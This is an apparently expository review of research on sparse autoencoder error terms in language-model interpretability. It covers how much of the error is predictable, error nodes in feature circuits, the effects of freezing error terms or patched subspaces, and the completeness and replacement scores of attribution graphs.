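Imagine an SAE that rounds the first number of an activation to the nearest integer and drops the second. Given (5.3, 2), it returns (5, 0), so the error term is (0.3, 2). A weighted sum of the activation's numbers can predict the second part of the error, which always equals the second number, but not the first part, which is the distance to the nearest integer. The predictable part comes from a direction the SAE misses, and the unpredictable part from its distortion of something it captures.

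Engels and colleagues used public SAEs for Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted their predictions on 150,000 activations, tested them on another 97,000, and scored each prediction by R², the share of variance it accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

The paper summarizes the result as predicting about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm. The norm is the length of the error vector, so predicting it means predicting how large the SAE's error will be on a given token. R² for the squared norm ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 across SAEs. Predicting the vector itself requires predicting its direction as well as its length, and R² for that ranged from 0.15 to 0.72. The vector was less predictable for wider SAEs (those with more features in their dictionaries) and for SAEs that use more features at once.

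As Shi and colleagues point out, the score behind "about half" is an average over the coordinates of the error term, and coordinates can differ in variance. The score can therefore differ from the share of total variance that the prediction explains. Suppose an error term has two coordinates, which we predict with R² of 0.9 and 0.1, for an average of 0.5. The prediction explains 82% of the total variance if the first coordinate has nine times the variance of the second, but only 18% if the second has nine times the variance of the first.

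Shrinkage, where reconstructions are too short, explains only part of the result. If the linear prediction were only correcting for shrinkage, the errors would point in the same direction as the activation, and the cosine similarity between the prediction and the activation would be about 1, but Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5.

#### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues then split each error term in two:

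e = linear error + nonlinear error

The linear error is the prediction from the activation, and the nonlinear error is the actual error minus that prediction. In the rounding example, the linear error is roughly (0, 2) and the nonlinear error is roughly (0.3, 0).

In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, widening the SAE while keeping the number of active features fixed reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant. At other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat. Larger and smaller SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly.

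For layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve for the fraction of variance unexplained as 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317). The curve falls from 31% at about 16,000 features to 22% at about a million. It stays above 18.6% at any width, but that floor is an extrapolation and might not hold for SAEs wider than those tested, or for other methods.

Engels and colleagues explain these results by dividing the error into three sources:

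- features that the SAE hasn't learned, which become fewer as the dictionary grows
- a dense part of the activation, which no small set of features can represent
- "introduced error", which the SAE itself creates by getting the directions or coefficients of its learned features slightly wrong

They suspect that the linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and the dense part, and the nonlinear error mostly of introduced error. To check this, they treated SAE reconstructions as if they were real activations, so that they knew the true features, and added artificial noise to imitate the dense part and the introduced error. Their estimates correlated with the amounts they had added at 0.98 for the dense part and 0.90 for the introduced error. This supports the method on data that resemble SAE features, but the method worked less well on sums of random vectors, and real activations may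 contain structure that resembles neither.

The evidence from real error terms supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error, the one for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part. Its features also scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. The squared norm of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict, whereas a sum of sparse, nearly perpendicular features should have a predictable squared norm. If a feature is either absent or present with strength s, it adds s² when present, and a linear prediction can match this by multiplying the feature's coefficient by s.

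These findings show that error terms have structure and probably contain features the SAE didn't learn. They don't show that the model uses those features, because a linear function of the activation can pick out a direction that no later layer uses.

### How much of the error affects the model's predictions?

Engels and colleagues also added each part of the error back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the lost prediction accuracy returned. Each part restored accuracy roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error may have restored slightly more than that.

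We can't conclude that the nonlinear error contains information the model needs just because adding it back helps. If the SAE introduced that error by distorting its own features, adding it back only undoes the distortion. In the rounding example, the model does better with 5.3 than with 5, but the missing 0.3 isn't a separate feature that the SAE overlooked.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) supports the view that most of the remainder is noise, at least for one new kind of SAE. With this SAE, the model predicts text slightly better from the reconstruction than from the original activation. *ScopeSAE* reports that the error term is mostly orthogonal to the gradient of the prediction, so to a first approximation it doesn't affect the next token. Leaving out the orthogonal part of the error term produces the improvement. Adding back the part along the gradient lowers the loss by 0.111, so even this SAE discards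 a small amount of useful information.

Better prediction is also the wrong test for some purposes. An analyst usually wants to know why the original model gave its answer, including when the answer was wrong. A reconstruction that removes the cause of a mistake lowers the loss but describes the model less accurately.

The size of the remainder also doesn't determine how much it matters. *ReSAE* (2026) trains SAEs on the part of each layer's activation that a linear prediction from an earlier layer misses. In Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary ones, and so left a larger remainder, but the model kept more of its predictive accuracy when their reconstructions replaced activations at several layers at once.

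### Error terms as nodes in a circuit

The sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues can show whether error terms help with a particular task, which average loss over ordinary text can't. This is possible because their method treats error terms like features. Each error term is a node in a graph, with arrows coming in from earlier nodes and going out to later ones.

Each error term is scored the same way as a feature, by estimating its patching effect. This is how much the metric changes when the error term's value e is replaced with e′, its value on a second prompt. Here the two prompts differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. If e and e′ are the same, the effect is zero, so a large score means that the error term differs between the prompts and that the difference affects the verb. This is the swap test from the table at the start of this section, and a positive result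 is evidence that the error term carries information the model uses.

Marks and colleagues drew one such circuit for Pythia-70M, using sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, such as "The girl that the teacher sees". They kept only nodes with a fairly large effect, which left 86. Of these, 17 are error terms, and they appear at every stage from detecting the subject's number to choosing the verb form.

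A fifth of the nodes is a substantial share, but one error node isn't equivalent to one feature. A feature has a single coefficient, while an error term in this model has hundreds of numbers and could combine many small features. Marks and colleagues noticed that error terms had a smaller share of the total effect in circuits from better SAEs. We'd expect this if at least some of the effect comes from features the weaker SAEs failed to learn.

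Removing the error nodes in the residual stream by mean ablation severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform, however many features it included. Removing the error nodes of attention and MLP blocks did less damage.

This difference is expected because a residual-stream SAE has to reconstruct the sum of everything earlier layers have written, so its error can affect anything the model has computed so far. An attention or MLP SAE reconstructs only one block's contribution and leaves the rest of the residual stream untouched. Removing the residual-stream errors shows that the circuit depends on them, but it doesn't show what they contribute or that the model does its reasoning in them.

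Marks and colleagues also ablated features while leaving every error term in place. Removing only a few features from the circuit eliminated the model's performance on the task. So the error terms can't contain a complete second copy of the computation that works without those features.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows Marks and colleagues in most respects but computes each error term on the original prompt and holds it fixed, so only features can receive a score. Its circuits therefore contain no error nodes, whether or not the error terms matter.

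### Removing error terms and restoring features

*What is the functional role of SAE errors?* (Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues, 2025), an AI Safety Camp research project, investigates what the error terms contribute. It uses the same agreement task in Gemma-2 2B, a larger model with 26 layers. A typical prompt is "The girls that the assistants hate", which the model should continue with a plural verb such as "go".

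In the circuit that Marks and colleagues published for this model, a long chain of residual-stream error terms at the last token ("hate") leads through the layers to features at layer 18, including one for plural subjects. Kutsyk and colleagues suspected that the error terms were unfinished versions of that feature. If so, removing them should stop the model from computing the feature, and putting the feature back by hand should repair the damage.

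They tested this as follows:

1. They selected 16,433 prompts on which the model clearly preferred the correct verb, because their measure of performance was unreliable on the others.
2. They set the residual-stream error terms at the last token to their averages, in every layer except the final two.
3. They measured faithfulness, on a scale where 1 matches the intact model and 0 matches a model with every node set to its average. It came out at about 0.13.
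4. They kept the error terms ablated, but reset selected features to the values those features had in the intact model.
5. They measured faithfulness again, varying the layers and the number of features they restored.

Restoring the plural-subject feature alone was not enough. Restoring the 25 most important features at layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness from 0.13 to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the details of the ablation. Restoring features at layers 16 and 17 had little effect by itself.

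Most of the damage therefore passes through a small group of features at layers 18 and 19. The model computes these features wrongly without the error terms, and it mostly recovers when their correct values are restored. However, this experiment could refute the original idea more easily than confirm it. The restored features come late in the computation and carry much of the answer, so restoring them might repair many kinds of earlier damage, including damage unrelated to unfinished features. A helpful control would be to damage the earlier layers equally badly in some other way, then restore the same 25 features.

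Other ablations showed that the damage builds up over layers. Removing the error terms from a few neighboring layers did only moderate harm, and little harm before layer 10. Removing them from layers 11 to 18 reduced faithfulness to about 0.3. Over spans of eight layers, removing error terms did more harm than removing features, even when the features had a larger total effect by the swap test. Removing error terms may put the model in an abnormal state as well as destroy information, or the model may compensate more easily for the loss of features. Kutsyk and colleagues considered the results too noisy to settle the matter.

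#### Cross-layer superposition and its rivals

The idea of an unfinished feature comes from cross-layer superposition, a hypothesis proposed by researchers at Anthropic. In ordinary superposition, features overlap within one activation, while in cross-layer superposition, several layers each contribute part of a feature. An SAE trained on a single layer might detect the feature only after the last part has been added, so the earlier parts would end up in the error terms.

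This would explain why the error terms connect to one another over many layers and why the damage converges on layers 18 and 19. But Kutsyk and colleagues had expected one feature to restore nearly everything, and they had to weaken the hypothesis to cover a whole group of features. They also gave two other explanations:

- **Missing features.** The error terms may contain complete features that the SAEs never learned. Kutsyk and colleagues found it odd that about a dozen SAEs in a row would miss the same features on such a common task. They also thought it strange that the error terms were so much better connected to each other than to the SAE features at the same layers.
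- **Redundant features.** The error terms may hold cruder mechanisms from earlier in training, which the model still uses alongside better ones. The drop to 0.13 seems too large for a side mechanism, however.

The evidence for cross-layer superposition is also weaker than its fit with this experiment suggests. Shi and colleagues note that Anthropic's researchers found features spread over most of a model's layers, but claimed only that this was consistent with the hypothesis. Shi and colleagues add that spreading a feature over several layers doesn't by itself force an SAE to make errors, since an SAE at an early layer could in principle learn the unfinished version as a separate feature. Kutsyk and colleagues planned a more direct test with crosscoders, dictionaries whose features span several layers, but couldn't train good enough ones.

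#### Missing information or an abnormal input?

A commenter on the post raised the more basic objection that perhaps only the nonlinear error matters for the restoration result. The error terms may just keep the activation within its normal range. If so, removing them would give later MLP blocks an input outside that range, and those blocks would fail to compute the plural features even if the error terms contained no information about grammatical number.

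Kutsyk replied that this doesn't explain the swap test, in which replacing error terms with their values from the opposite prompt pushed the model towards the opposite verb. The objection also fits poorly with another of their results. They assumed that setting error terms to zero would take the model further from its normal state than setting them to their average. Yet restoring features worked better after zeroing, and restoring 100 of them at layers 16 to 19 brought faithfulness back to 1. The commenter agreed that the swap result greatly weakens the objection, though both explanations could be partly right.

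I think that is the correct reading of the evidence.

The swap test shows that error terms in this circuit carry information about number and that the model uses that information. Removing all the error terms lowers faithfulness to 0.13, but some unknown part of that drop may come from the abnormal input.

Hua's experiments with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, show how easy it is to overstate what error terms contain. The probes were trained to detect properties of short statements about cities, such as who was speaking and whether the statement was true. At first, probes trained on the error terms did better than probes trained on the full activations, which would have been remarkable because an error term is computed from the activation. A better training method improved all the probes and removed the advantage. Error terms do contain readable information about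 these properties, but there is no sign that the information is concentrated there.

The commenter proposed repeating the ablation and restoration experiment but removing the linear and nonlinear errors separately, which would distinguish the explanations better. If removing the nonlinear error alone caused most of the damage, the abnormal-input explanation would look much stronger. If the linear error were responsible, the SAEs would probably be missing real features. The commenter suggested that these features might be small in magnitude but spread over several dimensions, so an SAE would have to use many dictionary entries to represent them and its reconstruction would improve only slightly.

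## What goes wrong when a feature is edited and the error term is left unchanged?

A common approach is to edit a feature, work out how the features at the next layer will respond, and leave that layer's error term unchanged. This is milder than removing or replacing error terms, as the experiments in the previous section did. But Li found that in Pythia-70M, this approach can predict the model's output less accurately than assuming the edit has no effect.

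### Small edits can switch features on and off

Li mainly studied TopK SAEs. The encoder of a TopK SAE gives every feature a score, keeps the k largest positive scores as coefficients, and sets all other coefficients to zero. In the public SAEs for Pythia-70M, k is 16, so the 16th-largest score acts as a cutoff. A tiny change that moves a feature's score across the cutoff can therefore make its coefficient jump between zero and about the cutoff value.

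For example, suppose an SAE has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and keeps only the one with the higher score. An edit at an earlier layer lowers the first number of the activation slightly:

| | Before the edit | After the edit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | (1.02, 1.00) | (0.98, 1.00) | (−0.04, 0) |
| Reconstruction | (1.02, 0) | (0, 1.00) | (−1.02, 1.00) |
| Error term | (0, 1.00) | (0.98, 0) | (0.98, −1.00) |

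The activation moves by 0.04, but the reconstruction moves by 1.43, about 36 times as far, because one feature has replaced the other. The error term moves about as far in the opposite direction, canceling nearly all of the reconstruction's change.

Such replacements are common in real SAEs. Li took five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each trained on two neighboring layers of a small Pythia model, and zeroed the active features at the earlier layer one at a time. This changed which features were selected at the later layer in 74 to 89% of cases, depending on the pair. Even reducing a feature's coefficient by a tenth changed the selection in 19 to 25% of cases. When zeroing a feature changed the selection, the features that entered or left accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in coefficients, on average.

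Li then converted the coefficient changes of the entering and leaving features back into a change in the activation. At the median, this change was 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's actual change. Its component along the actual change was only 0.21 to 0.29 times the size of that change, so most of it pointed in other directions. As in the example, the change in the error term cancels the excess.

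When one feature replaces another, Li proves that

size of the decoded change ≥ cutoff × distance between the two feature directions − 3R

where R is the largest change in any feature's score, and the feature directions have length 1. In the example, the right-hand side is 1.02 × 1.41 − 3 × 0.04, or about 1.32, and the decoded change is 1.43. Making the edit smaller reduces R but doesn't reduce the first term. Smaller edits therefore cause fewer replacements, but each replacement remains about as large.

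### Correct coefficients with an old error term

Li compared two ways of using the model's derivatives to predict the next layer's coefficients. The "standard graph" keeps the same features selected, as attribution graphs usually do. Li's proposed "margin graph" updates the scores of all features, then reapplies the cutoff. When Li zeroed a feature at layer 3, the standard graph's median error at layer 4 was 74% of the size of the true coefficient change, compared with 12% for the margin graph.

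Li tested whether better coefficients also predict the output better, using prompts such as "The author near the cabinets", after which the model should prefer "is" to "are". The metric was the score of the correct verb minus the score of the incorrect one. Li put the predicted coefficients into layer 4, kept the old error term, and ran the rest of the model. The table gives the average error in the predicted change of the metric, over 4,893 edits whose true effect was at least 0.034.

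| Coefficients at layer 4, with the old error term | Average error |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| Standard graph plus randomly chosen entering features | 0.185 |
| Unchanged coefficients (predicting no effect) | 0.237 |
| Exact coefficients after the edit | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The row for exact coefficients is the most informative. It uses the coefficients the SAE actually has after the edit, so the whole error of 0.269 comes from keeping the old error term. With the new error term, the patch would reproduce the edited activation exactly, and Li confirmed that the output then matched too.

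The two-number example shows how correct coefficients can lead to a badly wrong activation. Adding the new reconstruction (0, 1.00) to the old error term (0, 1.00) gives (0, 2.00), but the true activation is (0.98, 1.00). The second number is counted twice because it was in the error term before the edit and is in the reconstruction afterwards. The standard graph wrongly keeps the first feature selected and lowers its coefficient to 0.98, but adding the old error term to that gives the true activation, (0.98, 1.00). A reconstruction and an error term add up to the activation only if they come from the same selection of features, and the standard graph keeps the old selection along with the old error term.

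Double counting may also explain why the correct entering features did more harm than random ones. When Li added only the margin graph's entering features to the standard graph's coefficients, the error rose from 0.146 to 0.247, compared with 0.185 for random features. A feature that was just below the cutoff is already present in the activation, so the old error term probably includes its contribution, which is less likely for a random feature.

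The standard graph is also inaccurate, with an error 62% as large as the error from predicting no effect. In the example, it would have missed any change to the second number, because the feature for that number was not selected before the edit.

Li set the criteria for success before running the test, and the result was unfavorable to the method Li was proposing, so selective analysis is an unlikely explanation. The two graphs and the no-effect prediction also ranked in the same order at all three edit strengths. When Li reduced a feature by only a tenth, the margin graph's error was 0.163, compared with 0.103 for predicting no effect.

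### Errors across two blocks

The same mistake is more damaging when a calculation spans several layers. Li predicted how an edit at layer 3 would change the SAE coefficients at layer 5. Some methods first predicted the coefficients at layer 4, converted their change into a change in the activation, and passed only that to the next block. This treats the error term at layer 4 as constant.

| What passes through layer 4 | Median error at layer 5, relative to the true change |
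|---|---|
| Change decoded from the standard graph's coefficients | 0.884 |
| Change decoded from the margin graph's coefficients | 0.999 |
| Change decoded from the exact coefficients | 0.996 |
| Predicted change in the whole activation | 0.053 |

Predicting no change would score exactly 1, so even exact coefficients at layer 4 are nearly useless for predicting layer 5. The successful method multiplies the derivatives of both blocks in the residual stream and uses an SAE only at layer 5. SAE features can therefore describe the final result reasonably well even when they are poor at carrying an effect from one block to the next.

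### How far these results generalize

Li's measurements come from models with 70 and 160 million parameters. The output test covers one pair of SAEs, one task, and edits to one feature at a time at the last token. Li planned a second task, continuing a repeated sequence of words, but dropped it because Pythia-70M got only 44% of trial prompts right. These results show that keeping an old error term can fail badly, but not how often it fails in large models.

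The type of SAE also matters. Li tested one pair of ReLU SAEs, which keep every positive score, so a coefficient rises smoothly from zero instead of jumping. Zeroing a feature still turned at least one other feature on or off in 69% of cases, but the features that switched accounted for only 5% of the squared coefficient change. Their decoded change was 0.045 times the size of the activation's change, compared with 1.25 to 1.72 times for TopK.

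ReLU SAEs therefore avoid most of the spurious jumps, but their error terms still change when a feature is edited. At the median, the decoded change in all the ReLU features accounted for 38% of the activation's change along its own direction, and the error term accounted for the other 62%. Freezing the error term would leave out most of the activation's change rather than add a large false change. Li didn't run the output test on these SAEs, so we don't know how much freezing it would distort a prediction of the output. JumpReLU SAEs set a coefficient to zero unless its score exceeds a threshold, so their coefficients can jump too, but Li didn't measure them.

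### Feature scores and the omitted-variable term

In Li's test, the frozen error term is downstream of the edit. Keeping the error term constant at the edited layer is part of the edit, but it can still mislead researchers who choose features by how well they correlate with a behavior, because other parts of the activation may usually change along with the feature, and the edit leaves them unchanged.

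Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, analyze this mismatch. They fit a linear probe that predicts the model's output from a feature's strength across prompts, and use its slope to predict what an edit will do. They compare this with the edit's attribution, which is its effect to a first approximation, calculated from the model's gradients with everything downstream free to respond. The difference has three parts:

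probe's prediction − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

The omitted-variable term is the part most relevant to a fixed remainder. It equals

(p − u) · γ

where u is the average edit, p is the change in the whole activation that usually accompanies such a change in the feature, and γ is the average gradient of the output. It therefore measures the effect of everything that normally moves with the feature but stays still during the edit.

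In an example from Guo and colleagues, an activation has two numbers that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first number gives a slope of 1, because the output rises by 1 whenever the first number does. But steering (adding a fixed vector to the activation) by (1, 0) doesn't change the output. The usual pattern p is (1, 1), the edit u is (1, 0) and the gradient γ is (0, 1), so the omitted-variable term is (p − u) · γ = (0, 1) · (0, 1) = 1, which is the entire gap between the probe's slope and the effect of steering.

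Suppose a model represents the same property in two numbers, one captured by an SAE feature and the other left in the error term. An analyst who steers the feature and sees no effect can conclude that this direction has no effect on its own, but not that the model doesn't use the property. The model uses the number in the error term, which the edit held fixed.

As the example shows, the omitted-variable term generally isn't zero for a fixed steering edit. It is zero if nothing else changes with the feature, or if the output isn't sensitive to what does. The edit-gradient covariance, however, is always zero for a fixed edit. When edits vary across prompts, it is nonzero if the model tends to be more, or less, sensitive on prompts that get larger edits. Suppose ablating a feature changes it by −2 on a prompt where the gradient is 1, and by 0 on a prompt where the gradient is 0. The average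 effect is −1, but multiplying the average edit of −1 by the average gradient of 0.5 gives −0.5. Steering by −1 on both prompts gives −0.5 by both calculations, so the covariance is zero.

The Stein residual is the difference between the slope across prompts and the model's average local sensitivity. It is zero if the output is a linear function of the activation and can be large if the output levels off or has a threshold.

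More data of the same kind may not help. If the two numbers are always equal in the data, the observations fit equally well whether the output depends on the first, the second or their average. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this for edits that go outside the range of variation in the data. An analyst with access to the model can distinguish these cases by computing its gradients, which takes one backward pass per prompt.

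They tested the decomposition on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks including factual recall and simple arithmetic. For features chosen by one statistical selection method, the median attribution was 2.8 to 4.6% as large as the probe's slope, depending on the model. The omitted-variable term was typically 41 to 59% as large as the slope, and the Stein residual was 58 to 92% as large. So the parts of the activation that the edit leaves unchanged explain much of the gap between the attribution and the slope, but curvature in the model's response matters at least as much.

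When Guo and colleagues ablated single features, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect, while the probe did so in 17 to 35%. This comparison disadvantages the probe because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no effect for features that are active only at earlier tokens. Gradients predicted the effects of small steering edits almost perfectly, but for most features they became inaccurate at five times the feature's maximum observed activation.

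### Patching one direction while the rest stays fixed

A similar problem arises when researchers patch a single direction in an activation from one prompt to another. Everything perpendicular to that direction keeps its old value, so the rest of the activation acts as a frozen remainder. If h and h′ are the activations on the two prompts and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

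h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that patching a direction in a model's activations can change the output as intended even when the model doesn't normally use that direction. Its example is a network that copies its input. Given x, the network computes the hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third.

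The third value carries the signal. The first is "causally disconnected" because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is "dormant" because it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed. The table shows what happens when we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

| What we patch | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
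| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| The first and second values together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 works as well as patching the third value. The disconnected value differs between the inputs, and the patch writes part of that difference into the dormant value, which the network never does by itself. The directions in the third and fourth rows have effects of +4 and −4, which cancel in a normal run. Patching only one of them holds the other fixed, so the effects no longer cancel.

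Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task with Mary and John. To find where the model stores the order of the two names, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended. In an MLP block that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, patching the learned direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the block's entire hidden activation increased that preference by 8%.

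To check whether the learned direction's effect depended on the part that the block's output weights ignore, the researchers removed that part and patched along what was left. The effect of patching fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. For a direction learned in the residual stream, which they considered a faithful representation of name order, it fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

#### The reply, and a problem with its example

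Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the idea that such directions are illusions. The inputs determine the directions in which activations vary, and these can overlap with directions that later weights ignore. So a faithful direction can also have a disconnected part, and removing that part can weaken its effect.

They support this with the copying network, where removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1), the direction of the third value, leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the one direction everyone agrees is faithful.

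However, this calculation uses a vector shorter than 1 in a formula that requires a length of 1. Rescaling the vector gives about (0, 0.89, 0.45). The patch then adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the hidden values, which raises the output by 4 to the full 5. Rescaling therefore removes the drop in this network, whereas Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that it would make the drop larger.

Even with the correction, the test can't distinguish between directions that affect this network's output. The output is a single number that depends on the hidden values only through the direction (0, 2, 1), so removing the disconnected part turns any such direction into that one. The test therefore passes the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 as well. It can distinguish between directions in GPT-2's MLP block because that block has 768 outputs.

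Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The patch in the MLP block made the model choose the other name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they take as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that this is the wrong standard for a single block, because several components normally contribute to the choice, and three effects of this size together would reverse it.

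The remaining disagreement is partly about what to call these directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the copying network are artificial, since rotating the coordinates of its hidden values would make (1, 1, 0)/√2 the faithful direction. But they argue that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix separate components. They also find it implausible that so many MLP blocks contain two genuine representations that happen to cancel. Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as interesting discoveries about latent causal structure. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also became a co-author of the original paper in its conference version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

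#### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show how to analyze these cases without deciding what counts as an illusion. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In GPT-2's MLP block, if the effects added exactly, the rest of the activation would have an effect of about −55 percentage points, because 46.7 − 55 is roughly −8.

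Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this excess to how the directions are trained. The usual DAS training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, so it favors directions whose opposing effects lie in the frozen part. On a movie-review task in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, they patched the last activation before the output. Replacing this whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input, but patching only the learned direction moved the answer three times as far. When they changed only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared.

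This is good evidence that a large effect from a learned direction is a poor measure of how much the model relies on it. The directions from the new objective match the whole activation's effect because they are trained to, so this doesn't show that they are the right ones.

Comparing a part with the whole is a useful check, but the result depends on what the analyst counts as the whole. In the copying network, the suspicious direction has exactly the same effect as all three hidden values together, so comparing it with the full hidden layer would not reveal the problem. Comparing it with the first two values would, because they have no effect when patched together. The MLP block in GPT-2 resembles those first two values because information about name order can bypass it through the residual stream.

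## What do attribution graphs miss by freezing error terms and attention patterns?

An attribution graph freezes the error terms of every MLP block at once, along with all the attention patterns, whereas the analyses in the last section froze only one layer's error term or the rest of one activation. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to explain individual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, software that draws these graphs for open models with up to 14 billion parameters.

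### From the local replacement model to a graph

The graph describes the local replacement model. In this model, a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLP blocks, and the error terms, attention patterns and rescaling denominators are fixed at the values recorded on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues draw a node for each token, active feature, error term and likely next token, and compute the edges between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they then prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

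The local model matches the original on that prompt by construction, so the match isn't evidence that they share a mechanism. The test without error terms is more informative because the transcoder could have failed it completely. It chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. But this test compares only outputs, and Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that such a test can't distinguish between mechanisms that always produce the same output.

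The edge from a feature s to a later feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t), where w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓ · J_ℓ · e_t

Here a_s is the source feature's coefficient, d_s,ℓ is the vector it writes into the MLP output at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction the target feature reads. The matrix J_ℓ describes how the frozen attention heads and the residual stream carry a vector from layer ℓ to the target. For an error node, the error vector replaces a_s × d_s,ℓ.

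Suppose a feature with coefficient 2 writes the vector (1, 0). An attention head gives that token a weight of 0.5 and passes the vector on unchanged, and the target reads the direction (3, 1). The edge weight is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. If an edit elsewhere raised the attention weight to 1, the true contribution would be 6, but the graph would still show 3 because it keeps the attention weight at 0.5.

Error nodes have no incoming edges here, so tracing an effect backwards through the graph stops at any error node.

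### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph runs through features rather than error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes the replacement score as the fraction of end-to-end paths from the tokens to the output that run through features. The completeness score is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, averaged over nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the output.

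Both scores start by taking the absolute value of every edge and dividing by the total input to the receiving node. Consider a graph with one token, one feature, one error node and one output:

| Edge | Weight | Share of the receiving node's input |
|---|---|---|
| Token → feature | 3 | 0.75 |
| Error → feature | 1 | 0.25 |
| Feature → output | 4 | 0.80 |
| Error → output | 1 | 0.20 |

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The path from the token through the feature to the output has strength 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. The error node has one path through the feature, with strength 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, and one directly to the output, also with strength 0.20. The replacement score is therefore 0.60.

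In the completeness score, the output has weight 1 and gets 0.80 of its input from outside the error node. The feature's weight is its influence on the output, 0.80, and it gets 0.75 of its input from the token. The score is the weighted average, (1 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.75) / 1.80 = 0.78.

In larger graphs, the same path strengths can be computed from the matrix A of normalized edge weights. The series A + A² + A³ + … adds the strengths of paths of one step, two steps, three steps and so on. It equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.

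The replacement score is lower because errors compound along a path. If a fraction c of the input comes from outside the error nodes at every step, a path of n steps retains cⁿ, while completeness stays at c. This may explain why cross-layer transcoders score better than transcoders that write to a single layer. On a prompt that continues "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report these scores:

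| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Single-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

On another prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the single-layer ones. Path length could account for nearly all of the difference in replacement, since 0.80^2.3 is 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 is 0.40.

The scores of 0.80 and 0.61 are for this one graph, not averages for the method. Ameisen and colleagues plot averages over 260 prompts but don't give the numbers in their text. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Those models and dictionaries differ from Anthropic's, so we can't infer Anthropic's averages from these figures.

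Scores also depend on what the analyst counts as unexplained. When Ameisen and colleagues prune a graph, they count the removed nodes as errors. For a prompt about a fictional acronym, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 nodes, the default setting, and 0.58 with 27 nodes. The website Neuronpedia calculates scores with the same names for a subgraph the user chooses. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), only features the user has placed in groups count toward these scores. Scores also vary with prompt length. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* calculated both scores for 300 conversations and found that they rose with the number of turns, for reasons it leaves open.

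#### What the scores leave out

Taking absolute values hides cancellation. Suppose a feature receives +10 and −9 from other features and +1 from an error node. The error node supplies 1 of the 20 units of absolute input, so 95% of the feature's input counts as explained. But the error node supplies half of the net input of 2. If the feature switches on only above 1.5, it would be off without the error term. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, but that would raise the error node's share only to 1 unit out of 11, or 9%, still far below half.

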